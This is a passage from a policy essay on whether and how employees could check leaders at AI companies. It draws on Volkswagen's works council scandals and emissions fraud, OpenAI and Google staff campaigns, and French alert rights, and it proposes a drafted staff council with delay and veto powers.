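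The trial court found that the bonuses had not influenced Volkert's work as works council chair. Hartz said he had wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill, and the judges saw no sign that either man intended to betray the workforce. This is evidence against outright bribery, but if a representative merely stops asking awkward questions, a court will find little evidence of it. Volkert sat on the board that supervised Hartz, and he could hardly press for an inquiry into the personnel department's spending without exposing his own bonuses.

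Executives can also win over representatives without paying them. Wolfgang Franz, then president of the economic research institute ZEW, described reports of chief executives who won employee directors' votes for an early contract extension by supporting generous wage rises. Staff might be delighted with such a deal. If an AI company's chief executive offered everyone larger stock grants in return for support on a risky release, representatives who agreed would be serving their voters but failing to check the chief executive.

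### What a works council member may earn

Bernd Osterloh succeeded Volkert in 2005, and his pay led to another criminal case, this time against the managers who approved it. He earned up to €750,000 a year, according to the trade paper Automobilwoche. Unlike Volkert's bonuses, this money went through the pay commission.

Prosecutors accused two former personnel directors and two senior personnel managers of overpaying Osterloh and three other works council members. From 2011 to 2016 the council members received at least €4.5 million more than they should have, according to the trial court's findings in BGH (2023). Osterloh's voluntary bonus alone reached €560,000 in one year. The trial court acquitted the defendants in 2021 because it found that they believed the payments were legal, and some had relied on advisers who said so. On 10 January 2023 the BGH overturned the acquittals and ordered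 a new trial.

Under German law, serving on a works council is an unpaid honorary office. Full-time members keep the wage from their old job, with the raises and promotions that most comparable colleagues have had since. The BGH counted colleagues as comparable only if they had been doing similar work, with similar qualifications, when the member took office. Osterloh had trained as an industrial clerk and worked in assembly. The defendants argued that he could have become a manager, since he had passed the company's management assessment and negotiated with executives as an equal. The judges replied that basing his pay on those grounds amounted to paying him for his works council work.

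The strict rule could put off good candidates or make favours more tempting, because somebody who bargains with executives for a very large workforce may earn about as much as a production worker. Volkswagen said the ruling could have far-reaching effects on codetermination, according to a question in Lower Saxony's state parliament. The company cut some works council members' pay, and several of them sued. In a Volkswagen case in March 2025, the Federal Labour Court held that an employer who takes back a works council member's raise must prove that the raise was a mistake.

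Parliament changed the law in July 2024. Volkswagen had urged it to pass the bill promptly (Lobbyregister, *Behebung der Rechtsunsicherheiten bzgl. der Vergütung von Betriebsratsmitgliedern*, 2024). The office is still unpaid, but a member can now receive the salary of a better job if they meet the company's requirements for it and the company exercises its discretion properly. The employer and the works council may also agree on how to choose the comparable colleagues, and courts can overturn their choice only for gross error.

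These changes give honest managers and works council members more certainty, but do little to keep representatives independent. Management and the works council can still agree between themselves what the council's leaders earn, much as Volkswagen's commission did from 1991, and the law does not require them to publish the result.

### The board and the emissions fraud

From 2007 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software resembles the hidden instruction in the hypothetical case because it made a product behave well only when somebody was checking.

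No court has found that any employee member of the board knew about the software before September 2015. In 2017, German newspapers reported that Ferdinand Piëch, the former chair, had told investigators he had warned four leading board members about it early in 2015. Two were from the staff side: Osterloh and Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. All four denied his account.

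There is also no public record of the staff side asking about diesel emissions, though there was reason to. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two Volkswagens far exceeded the American limit. That December the company recalled about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

The staff side's actions in 2015 are better known. In April, Piëch tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The works council, Lower Saxony's premier and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned instead. Osterloh said of Winterkorn, "Together with him we have written an unprecedented success story". Huber became acting chair, so a trade unionist was leading the board when the fraud came to light.

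On 2 September the board's executive committee, which included Osterloh and Huber, proposed extending Winterkorn's contract to 2018. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to American regulators the next day. Winterkorn resigned on 23 September, and the committee said he had known nothing about the cheating. He later went on trial and denied the charges, but the court halted the case because of his health. In May 2025 the Braunschweig court convicted four other former managers and sentenced one of them to four and a half years in prison. Defence lawyers announced appeals, according to *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025).

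Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015) argue in *The Bug at Volkswagen* that codetermination weakened oversight by Volkswagen's board, because the board is supposed to make sure that employees do their jobs properly and obey the law, but employees choose half its members. They add that shareholder representatives at codetermined companies often respond by settling matters privately with management. The full board then meets less often and gets its papers late, so all its members know less.

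They also think Volkswagen's board members agreed with each other too much. Piëch wanted to build the world's biggest carmaker, while the staff and the state wanted jobs. Rapid growth suited all of them, which left nobody with a reason to distrust management. They add on CLS Blue Sky Blog that the fraud was in no party's interest, and they partly blame the families' extra voting power and the state's stake.

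The families' control may well explain more than the staff seats do. The families held half the shareholder seats and could choose the chair. Piëch was chief executive until 2002 and then chaired the board that supervised his successors. Few directors were independent of the families, the state and the workforce, so other shareholders had hardly anyone to ask questions for them. An openDemocracy article accepts that Volkswagen's patriarchal culture had to change but defends its governance model, in which insiders share control.

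Cheating on emissions also happened at companies without codetermination. Fiat Chrysler had a controlling family but no employee directors, and its American business pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy over diesel emissions. The American engine maker Cummins, which had no controlling family or employee directors, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over similar allegations, without admitting wrongdoing. This kind of fraud can therefore happen without staff seats on the board, though those seats might still have made Volkswagen's fraud harder to catch.

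Employee directors were little protection against the fraud, though the evidence doesn't show that they caused it. Their contacts in the workforce should have been their great advantage. Engineers in more than one department knew about the software, yet there is no sign that any of them told a staff representative. Osterloh wrote to employees afterwards that Volkswagen needed a climate in which people could report problems openly to their superiors. The employee directors had also just helped save Winterkorn's job, which gave them less reason to look for his failures.

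### Jobs and plants

The same representatives opposed management forcefully over jobs. In autumn 2021 the chief executive, Herbert Diess, suggested that Volkswagen might have 30,000 jobs too many. Daniela Cavallo, who had succeeded Osterloh as works council chair, attacked him in public. The board reduced his responsibilities that December and replaced him in 2022. Staff opposition was not the only cause, because he had also lost the families' support, partly over delays to new software.

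In September 2024 Volkswagen cancelled a job guarantee that dated from 1994, and Cavallo told workers the next month that management wanted to close at least three German plants. About 100,000 people joined each of two short strikes in December. The settlement, reached just before Christmas, ruled out immediate plant closures, as well as compulsory redundancies until the end of 2030.

In return, the staff accepted the loss of more than 35,000 jobs by 2030, through early retirement and voluntary departures, and gave up pay rises. The Dresden plant stopped making cars in December 2025, as agreed, and the Osnabrück plant had work only until 2027. The settlement also replaced the bonus for 25 years' service, worth 1.45 months' pay, with a flat €6,000. *VW-Aktie stabil* reports that a labour court ruled in 2026 that Volkswagen could not apply this cut to two employees whose anniversaries fell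 on 1 January 2025, because the parties did not sign until three weeks later. Volkswagen could still appeal.

So it would be wrong to conclude that management had bought the works council. Even Volkert helped save up to 30,000 jobs in the years when he began taking secret bonuses. But these disputes involved obvious threats to the livelihoods of the people who elect the representatives. In the diesel case, the main victims were customers and people who breathed the exhaust, and a staff representative who exposed the fraud would have put Volkswagen jobs at risk.

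### Protecting representatives from capture

Publishing representatives' pay would have been the easiest way to stop the bonuses in Volkert's case, because Hartz could pay them only while they were secret. At an AI company, the published figures should include stock grants, travel and any job for a partner or relative. An outside panel could then set the pay by formula. If ten colleagues who had the same job as the representative on election day now earn $520,000 on average, the representative would earn the same, whatever management thought of their work. German unions go further with the separate fees for sitting on a supervisory board. They require their members to give most of that money to a foundation.

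Term limits would address a kind of dependence that develops more slowly. By the time Volkert left, he had not worked an ordinary job for 27 years. Osterloh chaired the works council for 16 years and then became personnel director of Traton, Volkswagen's truck business. The move was legal, but a representative who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who could offer it. An AI company could limit representatives to two four-year terms and bar them from executive posts for two years afterwards. It should also guarantee their old jobs back, because otherwise only people with nothing to lose would stand. Frequent turnover would bring in less experienced people, which was a weakness at the Spanish cooperative Fagor, so elections should replace only half the council at a time.

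German employees elect their works councils by secret ballot, which protects voters from retaliation but does not stop a company from helping the candidates it likes. The engineering group Siemens secretly paid about €30 million to the head of AUB, an employee association that competed with IG Metall in works council elections. In that case, BGH (2010), the judges held that secretly financing candidates can be criminal interference in an election. Candidates should therefore have to disclose who pays for their campaigns. Secrecy is harder to justify for votes inside the council, because staff need to know which members gave in to management. The council could elect its chair by secret ballot and publish its members' other votes once any trade secrets they revealed were out of date.

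Separate funding would remove the opportunity that Hartz and Gebauer had. German employers must pay a works council's necessary costs, and at Volkswagen this let one manager pay for whatever the council's leaders wanted. A company could instead give the council a sum equal to a fixed share of payroll. At a company with a $3 billion annual payroll, 0.05% would be $1.5 million. An outside auditor would check the accounts, and every payment would need two signatures. In the United States, the money might have to come from members' dues, since employers are not allowed to finance a body that deals with them over working conditions.

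Some of that budget should go on outside experts. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions with a grant of roughly $70,000, an amount the company's supervisory board could easily have afforded. A German supervisory board can hire its own experts, but only by majority vote, so members who prefer not to know can block the hire. An AI company could let any two staff representatives hire an expert without a board vote. Staff should also choose an expert who owns no stock in the company and doesn't depend on its growth, unlike nearly everyone on Volkswagen's board.

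## Whether staff would use their power against their leaders, and how long they will have it

Volkswagen's workers went on strike in 2024 because management had threatened their plants. But even honest staff representatives at an AI company could not count on their colleagues to oppose a release that would make most of them richer. The best evidence on whether AI staff would act against their leaders is how they have used the informal power they already have since 2023.

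### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no details. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had led the push to fire him, according to Fortune (2024). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned the same day.

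Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gave the staff another place to work. Just after midnight on Monday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. Less than seven hours later, according to the dated briefings in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, news broke that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Over 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, eventually signed the letter, which also demanded that OpenAI reinstate Altman and Brockman.

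Altman was back within five days. The staff did not get everything they wanted, because Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors, kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. But employees with no legal power over the board had forced it to reverse a dismissal it was fully entitled to make.

Altman was popular, and loyalty to him is the simplest explanation. But it doesn't explain why Sutskever signed, since he had just helped to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the decision and wanted to reunite the company, so he seems to have signed mainly to stop OpenAI from falling apart. Many of his colleagues may have shared that worry.

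Money also mattered. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so more than 300 of the signers must have joined that year, and most of these newer employees probably had few shares ready to sell. But they still had a financial interest in the company's survival, because the shares they expected to receive later would be worth little if it collapsed.

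The board's silence gave staff another reason to sign. They complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their charge against Altman, despite repeated requests. Two accounts of the dispute came out only after staff had signed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in May 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors but that his conduct did not require his removal.

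All these motives pointed the same way, so we can't tell from the near-unanimous letter which was strongest. An open list also puts pressure on the last few people who haven't signed. Distrust was the motive a company could most easily have fixed. If two elected staff representatives had read the directors' reasons in confidence that weekend and told colleagues that the reasons were serious, fewer people might have signed. If the representatives had instead found the reasons thin, the staff would have had better grounds for their revolt.

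### Letters against military work

OpenAI's employees had their chief executive on their side in 2023. Staff who opposed military uses of AI in 2026 did not.

Early that year Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees that they wouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by calling the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for companies with ties to US adversaries. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing both uses of their own companies' models. Later, over 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of all classified work.

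Google and OpenAI both agreed to classified work for "any lawful use" anyway. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already defended Google's looser policy on weapons, citing "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and saying that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. There is no public record of a strike or mass resignation after either letter.

The roughly 600 signers made up about 0.3% of Google's workforce. In 2018, when Google was less than half its present size, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Google did not renew the contract, but Lovely notes that Palantir took it over, so the staff changed what their employer did without ending the project.

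The government had also made refusing riskier. When Google refused in 2018, it gave up one contract. By 2026 its leaders had seen what the administration did to Anthropic, and a few hundred signatures were unlikely to worry them as much as the risk of similar treatment.

### Pacing the Frontier

Far more senior people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary. Its 1,224 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

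TheZvi reproduces a count of signers by company, set against the number of employees listed on LinkedIn that day:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The OpenAI figure later rose to 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October.

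The signers asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. They did not ask their employers to slow down, which probably made it easier for executives to join them. TheZvi considers the cautious wording a strength, because people who disagreed about when to slow down could all support it. The same caution makes the letter weak evidence that staff would resist their leaders. The letter may have helped to make a slowdown a respectable idea, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

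After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, employees at several companies urged top executives to pause development, The Irish Times reports. One of Coxon's colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some wanted to stop training new models entirely, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

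Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Staff pressure may have contributed to both decisions, but the year's security incidents, which also worried executives, may have contributed too. No group of employees is publicly known to have refused to train a model.

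### The president's second $25 million

The clearest case of staff making a leader back down involved political donations. In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. The group expected another $25 million from them in 2026.

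OpenAI's staff objected. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, Lovely (2026) reported for Semafor in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views.

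Semafor based its account on leaked messages from Slack, the company's internal chat service. According to a summary of the messages in Emarat Al Youm's *رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط الموظفين* (2026), staff warned that Brockman's politics were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic. Ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained that message, and Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) quotes it.

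The staff deserve some of the credit, though perhaps less than Semafor gave them in its headline. Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have been responding to earlier criticism from colleagues, or he may have had his own doubts, since he said that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

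He also gave up little that belonged to OpenAI, since the money was his and his wife's and he could change his mind without losing a customer or delaying a model. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and by October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it $50 million.

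*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. The total, about $31,000 each on average, was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

Staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's lobbying. The company dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger bill instead. It later backed independent audits in California. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers say they helped bring about these changes. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi says executives were also adapting to a public backlash against AI.

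### When staff act, and when they win

These episodes, together with the Google petition on layoffs, sort roughly as follows:

| Episode | Staff involved | Position of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Over 700 | With the chief executive, against the board, and partly for their own shares | Altman returned |
| Joint letter on military use, 2026 | Nearly 1,100 | Against leaders | Both companies signed |
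| Google letter on classified work, 2026 | Over 600 | Against leaders | Google signed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,224 | With leaders | Endorsements, no new law by December |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | No public count | Against one leader | No second $25 million |
| Google petition on layoffs, 2026 | 4,500 | Against leaders, for their own jobs | Talks with one of Pichai's staff |

AI staff oppose their leaders over more than jobs and money. At Google, nearly five times as many people signed the letter on military use as signed *Pacing the Frontier*, even though Google's leaders wanted the contract. Google's layoffs petition drew more signatures than either, however, and at OpenAI more than three times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* as signed the military letter.

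What leaders stood to lose by giving way explains the results better. They gave way over a private donation and a statement about it. They kept the Pentagon contracts, which had commercial value and the government wanted. Staff made their strongest threat, a mass departure, only in 2023, when the chief executive supported them and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

That record gives little reason to expect staff to stop a profitable release by walking out. They may be more willing to oppose an order like the hidden instruction in the hypothetical case, because the chief executive would have secretly manipulated them and the company would lose no revenue by removing the instruction. OpenAI's employees reacted strongly in 2023 to an unexplained decision by people above them, and the hidden instruction would be more sinister than that decision.

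Curi describes the dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers in October as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Korbak and colleagues said in their open letter that the firings had left former colleagues guessing "where the line is". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Jasmine Wang, one of the three, urged employees to "take a stand now". OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023. This time there was no public threat of a mass departure. Staff may have believed OpenAI's account, been afraid, or been unable to judge between the two sides.

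### Money and the secret ballot

Staff who own shares have a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower the price. Anthropic's stock-market listing and OpenAI's planned one strengthen that reason, because employees can see, or soon will see, how much a bad headline costs them. But wealth can also make people bolder. An employee who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose a job, whereas one whose shares have not yet vested (become fully theirs) may feel trapped.

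How strongly money deters staff also depends on what they have to do. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of stock, and a six-month delay to a release would cut the share price by 5%. Resigning in protest would cost the engineer their unvested shares, which might be worth $1 million. The delay would cost them $150,000, but voting for it in a secret ballot makes that loss more likely only if their vote decides the result. Even if the chance of that is 1%, which is high for a large electorate, the expected cost of their vote is $1,500.

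Petitions and resignations may therefore understate how many people would support a formal check. A secret ballot would also protect voters from managers who might hold their views against them, but it would let people who had signed a popular letter under pressure from colleagues vote against what it called for.

### Scarcity against automation

Staff have leverage because companies struggle to replace them. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The warning to Brockman about people leaving for Anthropic also relied on staff being hard to replace, and it worked only because Anthropic wanted to hire them.

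AI researchers are trying to build systems that would end the shortage. Lovely points out that if they succeed, they will be the first to lose their leverage. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

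Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company notes that its own models made the ratings behind the second. "Leads" means leading under human supervision. The first figure does not mean that Anthropic could dismiss four-fifths of its engineers, because people still have to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. A straight line through the February and August ratings would reach 100% in early 2028, but two points are too few for a reliable forecast, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

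In the meantime, automation could strengthen some employees' position. Suppose 100 researchers do equal shares of a company's work and 40 of them strike. Without AI, the company loses 40% of its output. If the other 60 can supervise AI that replaces 25% of the company's normal output, the loss falls to 15%. But if only the strikers know how to supervise the AI, the company loses the AI's work too.

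Leverage would then be concentrated in a few people, probably research leads. They are the staff most likely to count as supervisors, who have no strike protection under American law, to own a lot of stock and to work closely with executives. A dozen of them acting together could still put a lot of pressure on leaders, but they would have more to lose, and colleagues who were easy to replace would depend on the leads' goodwill.

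Researchers could also become less valuable to other employers. Mills reports a debate at the AI companies about keeping their most powerful models for internal use. A researcher who did their best work with such a model would lose access to it if they left, and a rival with a similar model might not need to hire them.

### Whether rights would outlast the leverage

A right that a court will enforce does not depend on how hard staff are to replace. The John Lewis Partnership could replace its shop assistants quite easily, yet they elect the council that can dismiss the Partnership's chair. If AI staff obtained a similar right while companies were competing for them, they might keep it after the competition ended.

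German steelworkers kept their seats on company boards after the postwar occupation because they still had enough power to defend them when their future was in doubt. From 1947 they held half the supervisory board seats at steel companies in the British occupation zone, but by 1950 it was unclear whether the new West German state would preserve the arrangement. More than 90% of the metalworkers and miners who voted in union ballots supported a strike over it, and in 1951 parliament wrote it into law and extended it to coal mining. The law now covers far fewer companies, because Germany has closed its hard coal mines and its steel industry has shrunk.

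DeepMind's founders had less success. Lovely reports that in 2014 they turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much to them as Google's because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google promised the board and agreed to keep DeepMind's technology away from militaries. The founders had the most leverage just before the sale, and they used it to ask for limits on the buyer. But neither the staff nor any outside body could enforce the two promises after the sale, and both lapsed.

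Even an enforceable right could lose its value if a company cut most of its staff. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees gives them an elected council with a veto, then automates most of its work and keeps 200 people. Its leaders would have chosen those 200, and 101 of them could elect a council that approved everything the leaders proposed. The people who had lost their jobs would have the strongest reason to object but could no longer vote. A clause could transfer the veto to an outside trustee if the workforce fell below a set size, but staff would have to secure that clause before the layoffs began.

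Staff have mostly used their leverage on single decisions. The signers of the 2026 letters wanted either company leaders to refuse certain military work or the government to prepare for a slowdown. OpenAI's employees wanted their president to stop funding a campaign group. Apart from the union bid at Google DeepMind, none of these campaigns is known to have demanded a lasting right over the company's decisions.

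## Staff vetoes and disclosure rights: how they could be written and what they could stop

If staff at an AI company did demand a lasting right, they would have to decide how much power to ask for. Leaders can consult people and then ignore their opinion. A veto can stop a dangerous release, but staff might also use it to block a safe and valuable one. Between these extremes are several other rights, and laws or proposals already exist for each:

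| Right | What staff can do | Existing law or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Be consulted | Give an opinion before leaders decide | Works councils in Germany and France |
| Delay | Hold up a decision for a time | German measures that need the works council's consent, until conciliators decide |
| Reach the full board | Make directors discuss a matter and reply | France's economic alert |
| Alert a regulator | Bring in an outside authority | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate |
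| Publish | Warn the public | Kokotajlo's plan to let staff criticise a safety case online |
| Veto | Stop a decision | The Spanish committee's plan for works councils, covering AI that affects work |

The order is only rough. Publication can be more effective than a delay if it frightens customers away, but it does nothing if the harm has already happened.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a 2024 proposal written for AI companies, recommends worker-run committees with more say over decisions that managers usually make. Their members would range from elite engineers to support staff. The proposal also favours board seats for employees. But it doesn't list the decisions the committees would cover or explain what would happen if management disagreed, so the committees might have only an advisory role.

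The proposal gives its strongest power, a golden share, to an outside organisation committed to the company's values. This single share with special powers would let the organisation "pull the emergency brake" on certain violations of the company's mission. The Collective Intelligence Project warns against relying too much on employees, who may lack information and may not serve the public when a few of them stand to make a lot of money. OpenAI's staff revolt in 2023 makes that a reasonable worry. But an outside shareholder, like Anthropic's trustees, can't stop something it hasn't heard about. A company could partly solve this by letting an elected staff council appeal to the shareholder, and by waiting for the shareholder's answer before going ahead.

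*Shared Code* also praises Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. At that ratio, employees with a tenth of the stock would have about 53% of the votes (100 out of 190). They could elect directors, but stockholders don't normally vote on whether to release a product. Founders who still work at a company may also count as employees, and they often own much of the employees' stock.

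### France's alert rights

French law lets staff representatives raise an alarm and, in some cases, requires leaders to answer by a deadline. Employees elect a works council, the *comité social et économique*, at companies with at least 11 staff, and the council has wider powers at companies with 50 or more.

A council that learns of facts likely to have a worrying effect on the company's economic situation can ask the employer to explain them. That request automatically goes on the council's next agenda, according to French Business Law's *Article L2312-63 of the French Labour Code*. If the answer is unsatisfactory or confirms the problem, the council writes a report for the employer and the company's auditor. The council can hire an accountant to help with the report, and the employer pays 80% of the fee, according to DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, a regional labour office.

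The council can then refer the matter to the board. If it does so at least 15 days before the board's next meeting, the board must put the matter on the agenda, according to French Business Law's *Article L2312-66 of the French Labour Code*. Under French Business Law's *Article R2312-29 of the French Labour Code*, the board has a month from the referral to discuss the matter and another month after its meeting to send a reasoned reply. Staff could therefore wait two months for an answer, and the company could carry out its plan in the meantime.

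Another alert protects people outside the company. A 2013 law created it after scandals over asbestos, the drug Mediator and defective breast implants. A representative who finds that the company's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment must alert the employer immediately. The employer must examine the situation with the representative and tell them what it will do, according to French Business Law's *Article L4133-2 of the French Labour Code*.

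A 2022 law, reproduced in Dalloz Actualité's *Loi n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022), weakened this alert. Staff can no longer go to the prefect, the state's local representative, if the employer disputes the alert or does nothing for a month. *Le droit d'alerte en matière de santé publique et d'environnement* (2025), a guide by the trade union federation Solidaires, calls the change a notable retreat and complains that the council gets no expert and no proper joint investigation. The guide gives three examples of the alert in use, one over heavy-metal pollution on the Paris metro in 2023 and two over lead paint and creosote-treated sleepers at the national railway, but reports no outcome for any of them.

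Like the EU directive behind it, the 2022 law also lets whistleblowers go straight to a public authority. Desbarats (2022), in *Lanceurs d'alerte*, explains that they can report a threat to the general interest even if nobody has broken a rule. French law could therefore cover a lawful but reckless release that German and American law would probably miss. The law protects unions that help a whistleblower, but it excludes national defence secrets, which would rule out much of what staff might want to report about a classified contract.

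France's alert for serious and imminent danger is much faster. According to INRS, the French workplace safety institute, one representative can trigger it, and the employer must investigate with that person at once. If they disagree, the council meets within 24 hours. If the employer and a majority of the council still can't agree, the employer must call in the labour inspector, who can start proceedings to end the danger. This would be a good model for an AI company, but it covers only dangers to workers themselves.

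Another alert could apply to the hidden instruction in the hypothetical case. It lets a single representative challenge an unjustified infringement of people's rights at work, including discrimination in hiring or promotion. If the employer does nothing, the representative can go to a labour court, as long as the affected employee has been told in writing and doesn't object. The court can order the company to stop and fine it until it does. A representative would have a strong case if the instruction made the model mark down union members for promotion, but the alert would be little help against biased advice on security.

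Even consultation can delay a French company's plans. The employer must consult its works council before deciding to introduce important new technology, including AI. If the council gives no opinion within one month, or up to three when experts are involved, the law treats its silence as a negative opinion, but the employer can still proceed. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre made an employer suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before the consultation ended.

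Mistral, the AI developer based in Paris, has far more than 50 employees, so these laws apply to it. Its council could use the economic alert if a release threatened to bring ruinous lawsuits. It is less clear that the council could use the public health alert, because a court would have to accept that a model is a product and that its ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a risk to public health. Both arguments are plausible, but no court is known to have ruled on either. Mistral is also a simplified joint-stock company, a legal form that doesn't need a board, so the staff's route to its directors depends partly on its articles of association. There is no public record of Mistral's staff using any of these alerts.

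### Drafting a right for an AI company

Suppose an American AI company agreed to give an elected council of nine employees a right to delay high-stakes decisions, and a veto that was harder to use. The rules might look like this:

| Power | Objections needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Put a question to the full board | 1 of 9 | Written answer within five working days |
| Delay a decision | 3 of 9 | Ten working days, which an outside arbitrator can extend once |
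| Veto a decision | 5 of 9, after a delay | Six months, unless the arbitrator finds that the decision is sound |

The agreement would first have to define the decisions it covered. If it covered only "releases", it would miss the hidden instruction. If it covered anything that "could cause grave harm", the two sides would argue over almost every case. A list of specific acts would work better:

- giving outsiders access to a model more capable than any the company has released
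- making a model favour particular people or conceal its instructions
- starting an internal project above a set amount of computing power
- selling a model to an army, intelligence agency or police force, or allowing such a customer a new use
- switching off a system that monitors a model

The council would learn of these decisions through a usage register, and the company would have to wait three working days after telling the council before carrying them out. It could then go ahead unless at least three members had objected, so that a divided or lazy council could not hold up work by not replying. Ten working days would give an expert time to repeat a safety test, whereas France's two months would be a long wait for a release that customers expected the following week.

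Leaders would always be free to shut down or restrict a model. For urgent releases, such as a model that finds security flaws, the agreement could let them give outsiders access for 72 hours if they told the council at once. The permission would then end unless the council or the arbitrator renewed it. Without this time limit, a chief executive could call every release an emergency.

Representatives would also need protection from dismissal. An employer that dismisses a local staff representative in France without official authorisation risks a €3,750 fine, and the person responsible risks a year in prison, according to French Business Law's *Article L2433-1 of the French Labour Code*. French law, as reproduced by Dalloz Actualité, also voids reprisals against whistleblowers. Once a whistleblower has shown facts suggesting that they made a protected report, the employer must prove that its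 decision was justified.

An American company could promise by contract not to dismiss council members until an arbitrator had seen the evidence. If OpenAI had made that promise and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had been council members, it could not have dismissed them on the basis of its own investigation alone. But a company that suspected a leak would want to cut off the person's access to secrets immediately. An elected substitute should take that member's seat the same day. Otherwise leaders could disable the council by accusing its most awkward members.

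Finally, somebody has to enforce the right. If it were part of a union contract, an American court could sometimes order the company to wait until an arbitrator decided the dispute. In Lever Brothers v. International Chemical Workers (1976), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a company from moving production from Baltimore to Indiana while its union sought arbitration. Since August 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to sign a contract with a stockholder that bars the company from taking certain actions without someone's approval. Founders and large investors use such contracts, but a trust holding one share for the staff could sign one too.

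The council should also have a limited right to publish. If leaders missed a deadline or ignored a delay, it could announce that it had objected to a decision, name the category from the list and report that the company had gone ahead. The announcement would not reveal model designs or customers, but regulators and journalists could use it to begin their own inquiries. Leaders would agree in advance that making the announcement did not breach the representatives' duties of secrecy. At a listed company, the announcement would have to go to everyone at once.

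### How many objections

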